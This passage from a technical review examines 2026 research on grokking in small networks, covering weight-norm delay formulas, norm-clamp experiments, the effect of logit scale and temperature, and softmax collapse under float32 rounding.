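steps. This is the 2022 estimate with measured norms in it. The preprint's own formula lacks the 2, because its proof uses a looser bound on how much $V$ shrinks per step, so it gives a delay twice as long. The proof also assumes that memorised examples have zero loss and no gradient, which cross-entropy never quite reaches.

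The preprint tested the formula on a one-layer transformer, trained on half the table for addition modulo 97 using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten seeds for each strength of weight decay. All ten runs generalised at every strength from 0.1 to 1. It then calculated an adjusted time, the delay multiplied by $\lambda$ and divided by $\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})$, which should be the same at every strength if the formula is right. The delays below are approximate, worked back from the adjusted times.

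| Weight decay | Delay (steps) | Delay × decay | Log of the norm ratio | Adjusted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12,100 | 1,210 | 1.94 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 4,200 | 1,260 | 2.37 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 2,100 | 1,070 | 2.40 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 990 | 990 | 2.28 | 434 |

The adjusted time falls from 625 to 434. The product of delay and weight decay varies less, so in this sweep the old rule that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay fits slightly better than the version that adds the norm ratio.

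The preprint reaches the opposite conclusion because it compares grokking times, which include the steps spent memorising. Grokking takes only six times as long at a weight decay of 0.1 as at 1, and the preprint attributes the shortfall from a tenfold increase to the norm ratio. But the number of memorising steps doesn't grow as decay weakens, and the delay after memorisation rises about twelvefold.

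None of the ten runs at a weight decay of 0.01 generalised. The preprint attributes this to the lack of a gap between the two norms, but the runs ended at 15,000 steps, and scaling up the delay at 0.1 gives an expected delay of about 120,000 steps. The squared norm was still falling when they ended, having dropped from about 14,700 to 11,900. The runs therefore fit the formula, but they don't show that such weak decay prevents generalisation.

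Strong decay is more of a problem for the formula. At a decay of 2, $V$ was about 600 both at memorisation and afterwards, so the formula predicts no delay. But the three runs out of ten that generalised took about 44,000 steps on average. Unless those three runs also memorised extremely late, something other than a change in $V$ delayed them.

### Testing the norm ratio on other tasks

Changing the task is a better test of the norm ratio, because the learning rate and decay can stay the same. When the modulus rose from 53 to 127, the ratio shrank and, as the formula predicts, so did the delay. But the delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585, much more than the predicted fall from 1,679 to 1,004.

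Multiplication fits the formula less well. Modulo 97, its delay was about 3.5 times as long as addition's, but the logarithm of its norm ratio was only about a fifth larger. The formula therefore doesn't directly predict the longer delay, although the preprint says it does.

The learning rate also had a bigger effect than predicted. Cutting it twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, should have made generalisation take about 20 times as long, but the average grokking time rose about 120-fold, from 840 steps to about 100,000.

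### Two definitions of the shrinkage rate

The March preprint also measured how fast $V$ fell after memorisation, and divided this rate by $\eta\lambda$ to get a constant $c$ of about 1.41. Weight decay alone would give a $c$ of 2, so the weights were shrinking about 30 per cent more slowly than under decay alone. One would expect this from cross-entropy, whose gradient keeps pushing the logits up. The preprint instead concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage.

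Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, used a better baseline two months later. They define

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{rate at which } \ln V \text{ falls}}{2\eta\lambda},$$

so that decay alone gives a $\kappa$ of 1. One-layer transformers had a median $\kappa$ of 0.24, about a quarter of that speed. (In the March preprint, the letter κ stands for a set of Fourier frequencies and has nothing to do with this rate.)

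On the same scale, the March value of 1.41 becomes 0.70, still about three times the May value. Part of the difference comes from the fitted curves. In the March fit, the norm levels off above zero, while in the May fit it keeps shrinking at a constant rate. Real norms do level off, which makes the average slope look shallower.

The May formula also replaces the final norm with $V_\star$, the squared norm at which test accuracy rises:

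$$t \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}.$$

Truong and colleagues set both constants, $\kappa = 0.252$ and $V_\star = 2{,}501$, from runs at one combination of settings. For a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 1 and a typical $V_{\text{mem}}$ of 11,900, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

They then predicted the delays in 26 runs with other learning rates and decay strengths, without refitting. The delays covered a 41-fold range and the average error was 17.7 per cent, slightly below the roughly 20 per cent variation between seeds. This is a good result for a formula with two fitted constants, but it is a weaker test of the norm ratio, since much of the range probably comes from the factor $1/(\eta\lambda)$. When the modulus changed as well, the average error rose to 23.3 per cent, and at a modulus of 53 it was 67 per cent.

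Truong and colleagues also tested whether the norm has to fall. Three ordinary runs generalised. Three runs with the norm frozen at its value at memorisation had not generalised by step 30,000, and neither had three runs in which they removed weight decay. In those six runs, the weight vector ended up 10 to 13 degrees from its direction at memorisation, compared with about 47 degrees in the ordinary runs when they generalised.

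The large norm might have greatly delayed generalisation in these networks without preventing it, so this result does not prove the researchers' conclusion that shrinkage is necessary. The frozen norm was about 2.2 times the norm at which the ordinary networks generalised, and 30,000 steps is only around ten times the usual delay.

### The weight-decay clock and momentum

In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a similar formula from a different starting point. Kim works at the Korea Institute for Advanced Study and is not part of the Hanoi team. The theory covers linear models trained with squared error and concerns which part of the weights has to shrink.

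As in Musat's two-weight example, the weights can move in some directions without changing any training prediction, and only the weight penalty moves them in those directions. Kim singles out the directions that still change predictions on new inputs. Test error stays high until the component of the weights along those directions has shrunk.

The optimiser in Kim's theory is gradient descent with momentum, in which each step includes a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step. A steady push therefore builds up to $1/(1-\beta)$ times its original size, which is tenfold for a $\beta$ of 0.9. With L2 regularisation the penalty is part of the gradient, so momentum magnifies it and shortens the delay. For weak regularisation,

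$$t \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{s_0}{\varepsilon},$$

where $s_0$ is the initial size of the part that has to shrink and $\varepsilon$ is the size at which it counts as gone. Decoupled weight decay acts on the weights separately from the gradient, so momentum doesn't build it up and the factor $1-\beta$ disappears. With a learning rate of 0.001, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 0.9, a tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 steps with L2 regularisation and 23,000 with decoupled decay.

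Kim also found delayed generalisation on modular addition, where the delay was almost exactly proportional to $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$. The slope on a logarithmic plot was 1.01, and exact proportionality would give 1. AdamW uses decoupled decay, so the momentum factor doesn't require a correction to the Hanoi team's formulas, though Kim's theorems don't cover adaptive optimisers.

The logarithm in Kim's theory includes only the part of the weights that affects outputs on new inputs but not on the training set. The total norm also includes the weights the network needs to fit its training data, which can differ from task to task. That may be why the ratio of total norms predicts the delay so poorly when the task changes. Kim states that the theory doesn't explain how new features form, why accuracy jumps suddenly, or why grokking occurs without weight decay.

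### Holding the norm after memorisation

All these formulas describe networks whose weight norm can fall. In June, Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed. They trained an MLP with learned embeddings on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 59, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1.

Without intervention, these networks generalised at a weight norm of about 54.6. This value hardly depended on the amount of training data, staying between 54.8 and 56.4 when the networks trained on 30 to 65 per cent of the table. Such a stable value looks like a threshold that the network has to reach to generalise.

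The norm clamp tests whether the weight norm affects the delay. Once a network had memorised its training set, Truong and colleagues rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the norm at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 or 1.30 times 54.6. They ran 16 seeds per setting. For each seed, the starting weights, the data and the training before the clamp were the same at every clamp level, and only the held norm differed afterwards. The table gives the median step at which test accuracy reached 90 per cent.

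| Held norm | Relative to the free norm | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

Networks generalised at every norm, so 54.6 isn't a threshold, but they took about 19 times as long at the highest norm as at the lowest. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

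At the highest norm and the lower learning rate, a few of the 16 runs still hadn't generalised when training stopped at step 30,000, so 27,925 is a slight underestimate. None of the 16 had generalised by step 20,000, which was the limit in an earlier report where the team concluded that a high norm prevents generalisation altogether.

A finer sweep showed that the median time $T$ grows exponentially with the held norm. If $\rho$ is the held norm divided by the free norm,

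$$T \propto e^{7.64\rho}$$

for $\rho$ between 0.85 and 1.25. Each increase of a tenth in $\rho$ roughly doubles the time. The fit was similar for four moduli between 41 and 71, with exponents between 7.1 and 7.9.

Rescaling the weights at every step does not itself cause the delay, because the runs held at 1.00 times the free norm were rescaled in the same way and generalised in about the same time as an unclamped network. After a single rescaling to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the free norm, the norm drifted back, and the median time to generalise stayed within about 15 per cent of normal.

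This helps explain why changing the initial weights has had mixed results. If the norm's effect depends on how long a network stays at it, starting at a different norm should make little difference once weight decay has had time to undo the change. When Truong and colleagues started networks at a low norm and then trained them without holding it fixed, the networks generalised no sooner than usual.

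### Why step size cannot explain the effect

The effective learning rate, which Lyle and colleagues see as the main control on generalisation, changes too little across the clamps to produce a 19-fold effect.

If Adam's steps keep the same length, their size relative to the weight norm falls by a factor of 1.53, the ratio of the two norms (71.0 to 46.4). Suppose the network has to turn its weight vector through a fixed angle. If the steps all went in one direction, it would need 1.53 times as many, and the median time would rise from 1,492 to about 2,300 steps. If they went in random directions, progress would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, which would raise the factor to 2.3 and the time to about 3,500 steps. Both estimates are far below the measured time of 27,925 steps.

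Comparing opposite corners of the table tests whether relative step size determines the delay, without assuming anything about how the weights change direction. At a norm of 71.0 and a learning rate of 0.008, each step is about five times as large relative to the weights as at a norm of 46.4 and a learning rate of 0.001. If relative step size determined the delay, the networks with the larger norm and learning rate should generalise much sooner, but they took 11 times as long.

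Both calculations assume that the norm doesn't affect the length of Adam's steps. If larger weights shrink the gradients enough for ε to matter, the true difference in relative step size may exceed 1.53. But an eightfold change in the learning rate had so little effect that this difference would have to be enormous to close the gap.

Larger logits are a possible cause. In a homogeneous network with three layers of weights, raising the clamped norm from its lowest value to its highest would multiply the logits by about 3.6. This MLP isn't exactly homogeneous, but its logits would also grow. Clamping the norm can't separate the effect of larger logits from that of the norm itself, whereas changing an output temperature can.

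### Where the exponential law weakens

The exponential overestimates the delay at the highest norms. At 1.30 times the free norm, the delay was about 0.7 times the prediction for a modulus of 59 and 0.4 times for 41. Rounding could be part of the reason. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* reports that partly collapsed float32 networks generalised sooner than float64 ones at a similar norm. If the same happened here, the longest delays would be closer to the exponential with exact arithmetic.

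The effect also depends on the architecture. It was steeper in a one-layer attention model without layer normalisation, where the median time rose about 100-fold, from 718 steps at 0.85 times the free norm to 73,966 at 1.15 times. With layer normalisation, holding the output layer's norm above its usual value delayed generalisation by a factor of two at most, and holding an earlier layer's norm had about the same effect.

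Truong and colleagues point out that, with layer normalisation, the size of the earlier weights no longer sets the size of the outputs. Relative step size could also explain an effect of up to twofold. The 19-fold effect is therefore specific to networks in which the weight norm controls the size of the outputs.

On sparse parity, networks again generalised at a norm that hardly changed with the learning rate, but here the norm did change with the amount of data. Holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the weight decay.

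Truong and colleagues claim that no weight decay can reach the slow high-norm states on modular addition, based on free runs with a decay of 1 or more. Yet elsewhere in the preprint, networks with a decay of 0.3 generalise at a norm of about 63, almost exactly the third clamp level. If the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, those networks would take around 13,600 steps, close to the 13,426 measured under the clamp. This rough estimate suggests that modular addition and parity may differ less than the preprint says.

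### Delaying generalisation at a matched norm

The weight norm alone doesn't determine when a network generalises. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (April 2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues delayed generalisation in a one-layer transformer while keeping the norm on its usual trajectory.

They measured how evenly the network's features spread over the available directions. If direction $k$ accounts for a share $p_k$ of the variance, the normalised spectral entropy over $d$ directions is

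$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln d}.$$

With four directions, equal shares give an entropy of 1, and shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent give 0.42. In all ten seeds, the entropy dropped below about 0.61 before the network generalised, by an average of 1,020 steps.

They then mixed the network's internal representations during training to stop the entropy from falling, and generalisation came 5,020 steps later on average. Mixing could also have changed the weight norm, so in another set of runs they kept rescaling the weights to match the norm of a network trained without mixing. The average delay grew to 8,304 steps among the 28 of 30 seeds that generalised within 50,000 steps, so the full effect is probably somewhat larger.

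Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall in entropy, not the norm, is the main cause of generalisation. The control supports only the weaker claim that two networks can follow the same norm and still generalise at very different times. It doesn't show that the norm has no effect, because the team never varied the norm with the entropy held fixed. Mixing the representations may also just make the task harder to learn. Their MLPs showed the same fall in entropy without generalising, so low entropy isn't enough on its own.

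Their result is compatible with the clamp result. Holding the norm high and disrupting the features at a normal norm both slow generalisation. Both effects would be expected if the network has to build particular features and a large norm makes that slower.

### How much rests on one team

The clamp experiment is well designed, with matched seeds and a control for the rescaling, and it shows a large effect. The same team's statistics and interpretations need more caution. The March preprint mistakenly describes slower shrinkage as faster, and the entropy preprint reports a correlation of −0.248 with a confidence interval from −0.049 to 0.050, which doesn't include the reported correlation.

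Kim's results support the dependence on learning rate and weight decay, and both Liu and colleagues and Lyle and colleagues found that fixing the norm changes when a network generalises, but none of this work confirms the exponential law or its exponent. The team has released the code and the results for each seed, and the networks are small, so another group could repeat the clamping experiment with little compute. Ideally, they would use float64 and record the length of each update.

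## 2026: separating weight norm from logit scale

Clamping a network's weight norm at a higher level also makes its logits larger, so the clamp experiments did not establish whether weight norm or logit scale delays generalisation.

In June 2026, *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* separated weight norm from logit scale by changing the scale of the logits while holding the norm fixed. With cross-entropy loss, most of the norm's effect came from logit scale. The preprint's only author, Truong Xuan Khanh, also led the clamp experiments, so the preprint isn't an independent check on them.

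### Changing the logits at a fixed norm

The experiment trained MLPs on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 59 or 97, with 12 seeds per setting. A clamp held the weight norm either at the level where unclamped networks generalise or 15 per cent above it. An output temperature divided the logits by a fixed number before the loss was computed. The temperature isn't a weight, so changing it doesn't change the norm.

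Without a clamp, a network can offset the division of its logits by the temperature by growing its weights, which is why a very high temperature only postponed softmax collapse for Prieto and colleagues. The clamp largely prevents this. At the higher norm and modulus 59, the logits before division had a typical length of 34 to 36 at every temperature, so dividing by 1.5 made them about a third smaller.

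The table gives the median grokking time, and the logit scale after division at that point.

| Norm relative to reference | Temperature | Logit scale, modulus 59 | Steps, modulus 59 | Logit scale, modulus 97 | Steps, modulus 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 | 31.7 | 1,775 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 | 43.0 | 6,050 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 | 35.1 | 3,050 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 | 31.5 | 2,188 |
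| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 | 29.1 | 1,762 |

Raising the weight norm by 15 per cent made generalisation take 3.4 times as long at both moduli. A temperature of 1.7 then eliminated all of the added time, although the norm was still 15 per cent above the reference.

To estimate how much of the increase comes from the logits, the preprint compares networks at the same logit scale. For modulus 59, interpolating between the last rows gives about 5,170 steps at a logit scale of 23.9. Restoring the original logit scale therefore removes 83 per cent of the extra steps, compared with 89 per cent for modulus 97.

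These percentages make the logits look slightly more important than they are. The grokking time grows exponentially with the norm, so comparing ratios is more natural. At modulus 59, the 3.4-fold increase splits into a factor of 2.4 that disappears when the logit scale is restored and a factor of 1.4 that remains. On a logarithmic scale, the logits account for 72 per cent of the effect at modulus 59 and 81 per cent at modulus 97.

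The effective learning rate could explain much of the rest, which amounts to factors of 1.4 and 1.3. A norm 15 per cent higher makes each step smaller relative to the weights, which should lengthen training by a factor of 1.15 to 1.32.

Nearly all of the temperature's effect on training speed came after memorisation. Networks memorised the training set in 175 to 200 steps at modulus 59 and 200 to 250 at modulus 97, whatever the temperature. The same comparison can't show whether a higher norm affects memorisation, because with cross-entropy the clamp started at step 500, after the networks had memorised the training set. The preprint describes the clamp as starting before memorisation.

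### How well the logit scale predicts the timing

A larger set of runs combined four norms with three temperatures. The logit scale alone explained 97 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the grokking time at both moduli. Adding the norm raised this by only one or two percentage points.

Even so, networks with a higher norm usually took somewhat longer at a similar logit scale. At modulus 97, a network at the reference norm with a logit scale of 31.7 took 1,775 steps, while one with a norm 10 per cent higher and a logit scale of 31.6 took 2,100.

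The close fit also doesn't prove that the logits cause the delay, because the logit scale is measured at the moment of generalisation and partly results from earlier training. The causal evidence comes from changing the temperature.

One of the preprint's experiments shows that the logit scale doesn't determine the timing by itself. It kept the total norm fixed and moved part of it from the embeddings, which represent the input numbers, to the output layer. At modulus 97, the largest shift cut the grokking time from 1,975 to 1,150 steps, although the logit scale hardly changed (from 32.4 to 32.6). Neither the total norm nor the logit scale can explain the faster grokking, which the preprint attributes to the embeddings having less capacity.

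The temperature had a similar effect in a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation. Raising the norm by 15 per cent increased the grokking time from 1,238 to 16,112 steps, and a temperature of 1.7 reduced it to 3,462. But the measured logit scale didn't follow this pattern. It was 208 at the reference norm, 165 at the higher norm and 177 at the higher norm with the raised temperature. The logits in this network were large and erratic, so the preprint treats the result only as qualitative support.

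Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, held the weight norm of a one-layer transformer at values from 35 to 70 on addition modulo 97. Above the best value, about 45, each extra 10 units of norm made generalisation take roughly 31 times as long. The experiment used only three seeds at each value, but a different author had now found a steep effect of the norm.

Howe also studied a transformer that normalised its features inside the block but not before the output layer. When an auxiliary loss inflated this network's weights, only two of five runs generalised. Holding down either the total weight norm or only the output layer's norm let all five generalise. This fits the logit explanation, because the output layer's weights directly scale the logits.

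### Four runs from one saved state

*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* continued each network in four ways from its saved state at step 800, after memorisation, to check that the delay comes from the higher norm rather than the clamp's constant rescaling.

| After step 800 | Further steps, modulus 59 | Further steps, modulus 97 |
|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 4,225 | 1,950 |
| Norm held 13 per cent lower | 1,525 | 1,338 |
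| Norm held at its current value | 7,200 | 6,600 |
| Norm held 15 per cent higher | 24,162 | 21,600 |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison. Both networks start from the same weights and are rescaled in the same way after every step, but the one with the higher norm takes 3.3 to 3.4 times as long to generalise. So the delay depends on the norm the clamp maintains. The unclamped network generalises sooner than one held at its current norm because weight decay can keep shrinking its weights.

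These four runs don't separate the effect of weight norm from that of logit scale, because none of them also changed the temperature. A fifth run with a higher weight norm and smaller logits would have combined the two tests.

A one-off change in norm has a weaker effect. Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, took pairs of partly trained transformers and rescaled one network's weights to the other's norm without changing their direction. This moved the delay before generalisation only about 30 per cent of the way towards the other network's. When Truong swapped the directions instead, they largely determined which Fourier frequencies the network ended up with. Changing only the norm had no visible effect on these frequencies. The norm therefore seems to influence when these networks generalise, but not which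 version of the solution they find.

### Why squared error behaves differently

With squared error, a network that fits its training set must produce output vectors of length close to 1 on those examples, whatever its weight norm. If the temperature divides the outputs by 1.7, the network has to make them about 1.7 times as large before the division.

*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* reports that, under squared error at modulus 59, raising the weight norm by 15 per cent increased the logit scale only from 0.95 to 1.04, but generalisation took 1.9 times as long. At modulus 97, it took 1.7 times as long. Larger logits therefore can't be the main reason for the delay.

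Part of this effect is slower memorisation rather than a longer delay after it. In the squared-error runs, the clamp started at step 50, before the networks had memorised. At modulus 97, about two thirds of the extra steps came before memorisation. Because the clamp started at different points under the two losses, it is also harder to compare the size of the norm effect between them.

The temperature still affected the grokking time with squared error. At modulus 59 and the higher norm, a temperature of 1.7 cut it from 2,225 to 1,550 steps. Lazy training might explain this, since a higher temperature has the same effect as a smaller α in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, but the preprint leaves the cause open.

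### Why rounding sometimes brings generalisation forward

Large logits can delay generalisation before they are large enough to cause the rounding error called softmax collapse. In the preprint's comparison of float32 and float64, no examples collapsed at 1.15 times the reference norm, and precision made little difference to the grokking time. Softmax collapse therefore can't explain the main cross-entropy result.

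At 1.25 times the reference norm, 31 per cent of examples collapsed in float32. The float32 networks generalised at about 25,400 steps, but the float64 networks had not generalised by step 60,000.

This looks like the reverse of what Prieto and colleagues found, but their networks had no clamp, so the logits could keep growing and cause collapse in more and more of the training set. Float64 gave those networks more time to learn before that happened. Here the clamp limits the logits, and most examples still have an accurate loss in float32.

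Extra precision also helps less when the logits are already this large. On an example at the float32 cliff, the exact gradient for the correct logit is only about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Averaging over the training set can make it even smaller, so Adam's ε may shrink the resulting step. The faulty float32 gradients may do more than the exact ones to move the network away from its memorised solution, though nobody has tested this in the clamped networks.

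The preprint fits its exponential law only up to 1.15 times the reference norm. Extrapolated to 1.25, the law gives about 27,000 steps, close to the float32 result but less than half the float64 one. If the float64 result is reliable, grokking time in accurate arithmetic rises faster with the norm than the law predicts.

### How larger logits could slow learning

The preprint attributes the delay to softmax saturation, in which the network becomes so confident that its gradients shrink. Suppose the correct logit is 10 above the next largest. Increasing all the logits by 44 per cent, as the higher norm did at modulus 59, widens the gap to 14.4 and makes the gradient on that example about 80 times smaller.

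Adam would cancel this change if every gradient shrank by the same factor and stayed well above ε. In practice, larger logits concentrate training on the examples with the smallest margins, and some gradients may become small enough for ε to shorten the steps. The preprint doesn't report update lengths. Repeating the temperature experiment with a much smaller ε would show how much of the effect comes from shorter steps.

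Lazy training is also a possible cause under cross-entropy, because changing the temperature affects both laziness and saturation. So the experiment shows that the logits matter, but not exactly how they delay generalisation.

Howe's auxiliary loss offers some evidence that a weakened training signal delays generalisation. The loss groups the network's internal features according to the structure of the task. With it, an extra 10 units of norm made generalisation take 1.22 times as long, compared with 31 times without it. The auxiliary loss doesn't depend on the logits, so it can keep shaping the features after cross-entropy has become nearly flat. But it also gives the network extra guidance about the task, which could explain the difference even if saturation plays no part.

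### Fixing the length of the activations

A network's architecture can also limit its logits. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) rescaled a transformer's internal feature vector to length 1 before and after each part of the block. The output layer's weight vectors also had length 1. Each logit was 10 times the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and an output weight vector, so it lay between −10 and 10.

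This greatly limits naive loss minimisation. With 113 possible answers, the lowest average loss under these limits is about 0.005, at a logit margin of about 5.4, which is below the float32 cliff at 16.6.

On addition modulo 113, with a learning rate of 0.0001, the bounded networks generalised after about 2,400 steps, with or without weight decay. Networks with standard layer normalisation took about 54,000 steps. Training and test accuracy rose together in the bounded networks, so there was no separate memorisation phase. On multiplication, the speed-up was 13-fold.

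Normalising only the output weights did not remove the delay. The logits could still grow, because they also depend on the length of the feature vector.

*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* separately tested the several changes that Yildirim had made together, using addition modulo 113 and ten runs for every combination. For runs with logits multiplied by 10, the table shows how many reached 95 per cent test accuracy within 50,000 steps and how long those runs took on average.

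| Feature vectors fixed at length 1 | Output weights normalised | No weight decay | Weight decay of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (21,900 steps) |
| No | Yes | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (9,420 steps) |
| Yes | No | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (2,760 steps) |
| Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 (1,240 steps) | 10 of 10 (820 steps) |

Without weight decay, networks generalised only when both constraints were in place. This is also the only case in which the logits are bounded, because with just one constraint they can still grow through either the features or the output weights. The pattern was almost the same with a multiplier of 1, where nine of ten runs generalised under both constraints and none did otherwise. These results, from a separate team, are good evidence that unlimited logit growth can prevent generalisation in unregularised networks.

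With weight decay, fixing the length of the feature vectors made networks generalise 8 to 37 times sooner in matched comparisons. According to the preprint, this constraint changes both the geometry of the features and the size of the logits, so these comparisons can't show which change is responsible.

The preprint also varied the multiplier with both constraints and weight decay in place, so the network couldn't compensate by changing the length of its features or output weights. Average grokking times were between 580 and 820 steps for multipliers from 1 to 10, then rose to 2,000 at 20 and 5,480 at 50. Large logits also delayed generalisation in this setup, although rounding may have contributed at the highest multipliers.

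In an unconstrained network with weight decay, a larger multiplier had the opposite effect. All ten runs generalised with a multiplier of 10, after about 22,000 steps, but only two of ten did with a multiplier of 1, after about 44,000. An unconstrained network can offset a larger multiplier by using smaller weights to produce the same logits. A fixed multiplier or temperature therefore isolates the effect of logit scale only if the weights can't adjust in this way.

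### Normalisation methods with different lengths

Fixing the features at length 1 appeared to work far better than standard normalisation. With normalised output weights, a multiplier of 10 and no weight decay, all ten runs generalised. None did with layer normalisation or the related RMSNorm.

But *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* notes that it did not match the length of the feature vectors across these methods. RMSNorm gives the 128 entries of a feature vector an average square of 1, so the vector's length is $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11.3, before any learned rescaling. The logits could then reach about 113 instead of 10, and the learned scales could raise that limit further. The failures may have come from larger logits rather than the method of normalisation. Dividing the logits by 11.3 at the start and preventing the learned scales from growing would have made the comparison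 fairer.

### Networks with bounded logits that still failed

Bounding the logits doesn't always help. When trained to compose permutations of five objects, Yildirim's bounded networks memorised the training set, but their test accuracy stayed near chance for 100,000 steps in all ten runs, while eight of ten networks with standard layer normalisation generalised. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, a bounded configuration that worked on addition modulo 113 generalised in only one of ten runs on subtraction.

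Yildirim argues that fixed-length features suit modular addition because the solution to that task places numbers on circles, whereas permutations need a different structure. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it separately from other effects of the constraint. They show that a network can memorise without generalising even when its logits have a strict limit.

Yildirim also removed the delay by making attention weight all three input symbols equally, without strictly limiting the logits. This probably made the training set more informative, because a network that treats a + b and b + a alike has effectively seen both orders if it has seen either. Training on 30 per cent of ordered pairs then effectively covers about 51 per cent of the table.

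### A penalty on the logits

A penalty on large logits can also determine whether a classifier generalises at all. In *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi studied linear classifiers with two classes. One input feature has the same strength in every example and gives the correct class, while the others contain only noise. The loss on an example is

$$(1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \alpha z^2,$$

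where $z$ is the logit, counted as positive when the prediction is correct, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty.

Without the penalty, a larger $z$ always lowers the loss. If the number of features is more than half the number of examples, a classifier can typically separate the training examples using noise, and it overfits permanently. With any penalty, the loss has a minimum at one finite value of $z$, which is about 1.8 for $\alpha = 0.04$.

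A classifier that uses only the informative feature can give every example exactly this value. If there are more examples than features, no other weights can do so. The solution with the lowest training loss therefore generalises perfectly.

With a weak penalty, the classifier first overfits and then moves slowly to this solution, so weaker penalties lead to longer delays. The proof requires a linear model and an informative feature without noise.

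### Where the norm and logit accounts meet

For cross-entropy, the temperature experiment connects the weight-norm and logit-growth explanations. A larger norm delays generalisation mainly by making the logits larger, at least in small networks whose weights set the size of their outputs. This also helps explain the effect of weight decay, since smaller weights generally limit the logits.

The connection doesn't extend to squared error. Most of the mathematical theories of slow norm reduction assume that loss, so the temperature experiment gives no reason to reject them.

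Even with cross-entropy, an ordinary delay isn't just the time a network takes to shrink its logits. In the run that Varma and colleagues examined, the correct-answer logits rose while the weight norm fell. Furthermore, reducing the logits shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. At the reference norm and modulus 59, a temperature of 1.7 lowered the grokking time from 3,675 to 1,700 steps, but the networks still memorised within about 200 steps.

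## May to October 2026: removing the rounding error from the loss

In 2022, Nanda and Lieberum suspected that rounding in the loss caused late loss spikes, but the error looked too small to cause them. In May 2026, Hanqing Liu (not the Liu of the weight-norm account) and three colleagues explained how it could in *Grokking or Glitching?*, which traces slingshots to softmax collapse. In October, Jonathan Barron, Dan Gnanapragasam and Michael Tschannen of Google DeepMind published *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, which shows how to compute the ordinary loss without the rounding error. Both papers are preprints.

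### How the classifier and the features make each other grow

A network's last layer, its classifier, has one weight vector for each class. A class's logit is the dot product of its vector with the network's features, so the gradient for that vector is the logit's gradient times the features. In exact arithmetic, the logit gradients on each example add up to zero, so the average of the class vectors stays constant even as the individual vectors change.

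Softmax collapse breaks this balance because only the correct class loses its gradient. The wrong classes' vectors still move away from the example's features, but the correct class's vector no longer moves towards them, so the average class vector drifts opposite to the features. The same unbalanced gradient then pushes the features away from the average class vector, which makes the mean feature vector longer and speeds up the drift. Hanqing Liu and colleagues call this loop numerical feature inflation.

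Let $\bar w$ be the average class vector, $\bar h$ the mean feature vector, $K$ the number of classes and $q$ the total probability on the wrong answers. For gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, each step gives

$$\bar w \leftarrow \bar w - \frac{\eta q}{K}\,\bar h, \qquad \bar h \leftarrow \bar h - \eta q\,\bar w.$$

The combination $\bar h - \sqrt{K}\,\bar w$ grows by a factor of $1 + \eta q/\sqrt{K}$ at each step, while $\bar h + \sqrt{K}\,\bar w$ shrinks. The averages $\bar h$ and $\bar w$ therefore eventually point in opposite directions and grow exponentially.

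With plain gradient descent, this growth would be too slow to matter. For 97 classes, a learning rate of 0.001 and a $q$ of $10^{-7}$, the averages would take nearly 70 billion steps to double. If Adam magnified the gradients by $10^8$, the maximum its default ε allows, the averages would double in about 680 steps.

The loop also helps to explain why averaging over thousands of training examples need not make the error negligible. ReLU outputs are never negative, so these features share a general direction, and the errors from different examples add up instead of cancelling.

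The proof assumes that $q$ stays constant, that all examples of a class have nearly the same features, and that the features can move freely instead of depending on earlier layers. In the run the preprint examines, the mean feature vector grew slowly until most training examples had collapsed, then quickly, and ended up pointing almost exactly opposite to the average class vector. Even the correct answers' logits became strongly negative. This growth hardly affects the loss at first, because a shift in the average class vector adds the same amount to every logit.

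### The size of the step at a spike

Examples with more probability on wrong answers move faster along the shared direction, so examples of the same class spread apart. Eventually a few get so close to another class that their margins fall below the float32 cliff, and their correct-class gradients suddenly become nonzero again.

Adam's running averages are then still tiny. Hanqing Liu and colleagues estimate the resulting step for a single weight, using a learning rate of 0.001 and running averages that keep 90 per cent of the old gradient and 95 per cent of the old squared gradient. They take the gradient to be $3 \times 10^{-9}$ before the spike and $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$ when it returns:

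$$m = 0.9\,(3 \times 10^{-9}) + 0.1\,(1.19 \times 10^{-7}) = 1.46 \times 10^{-8}$$

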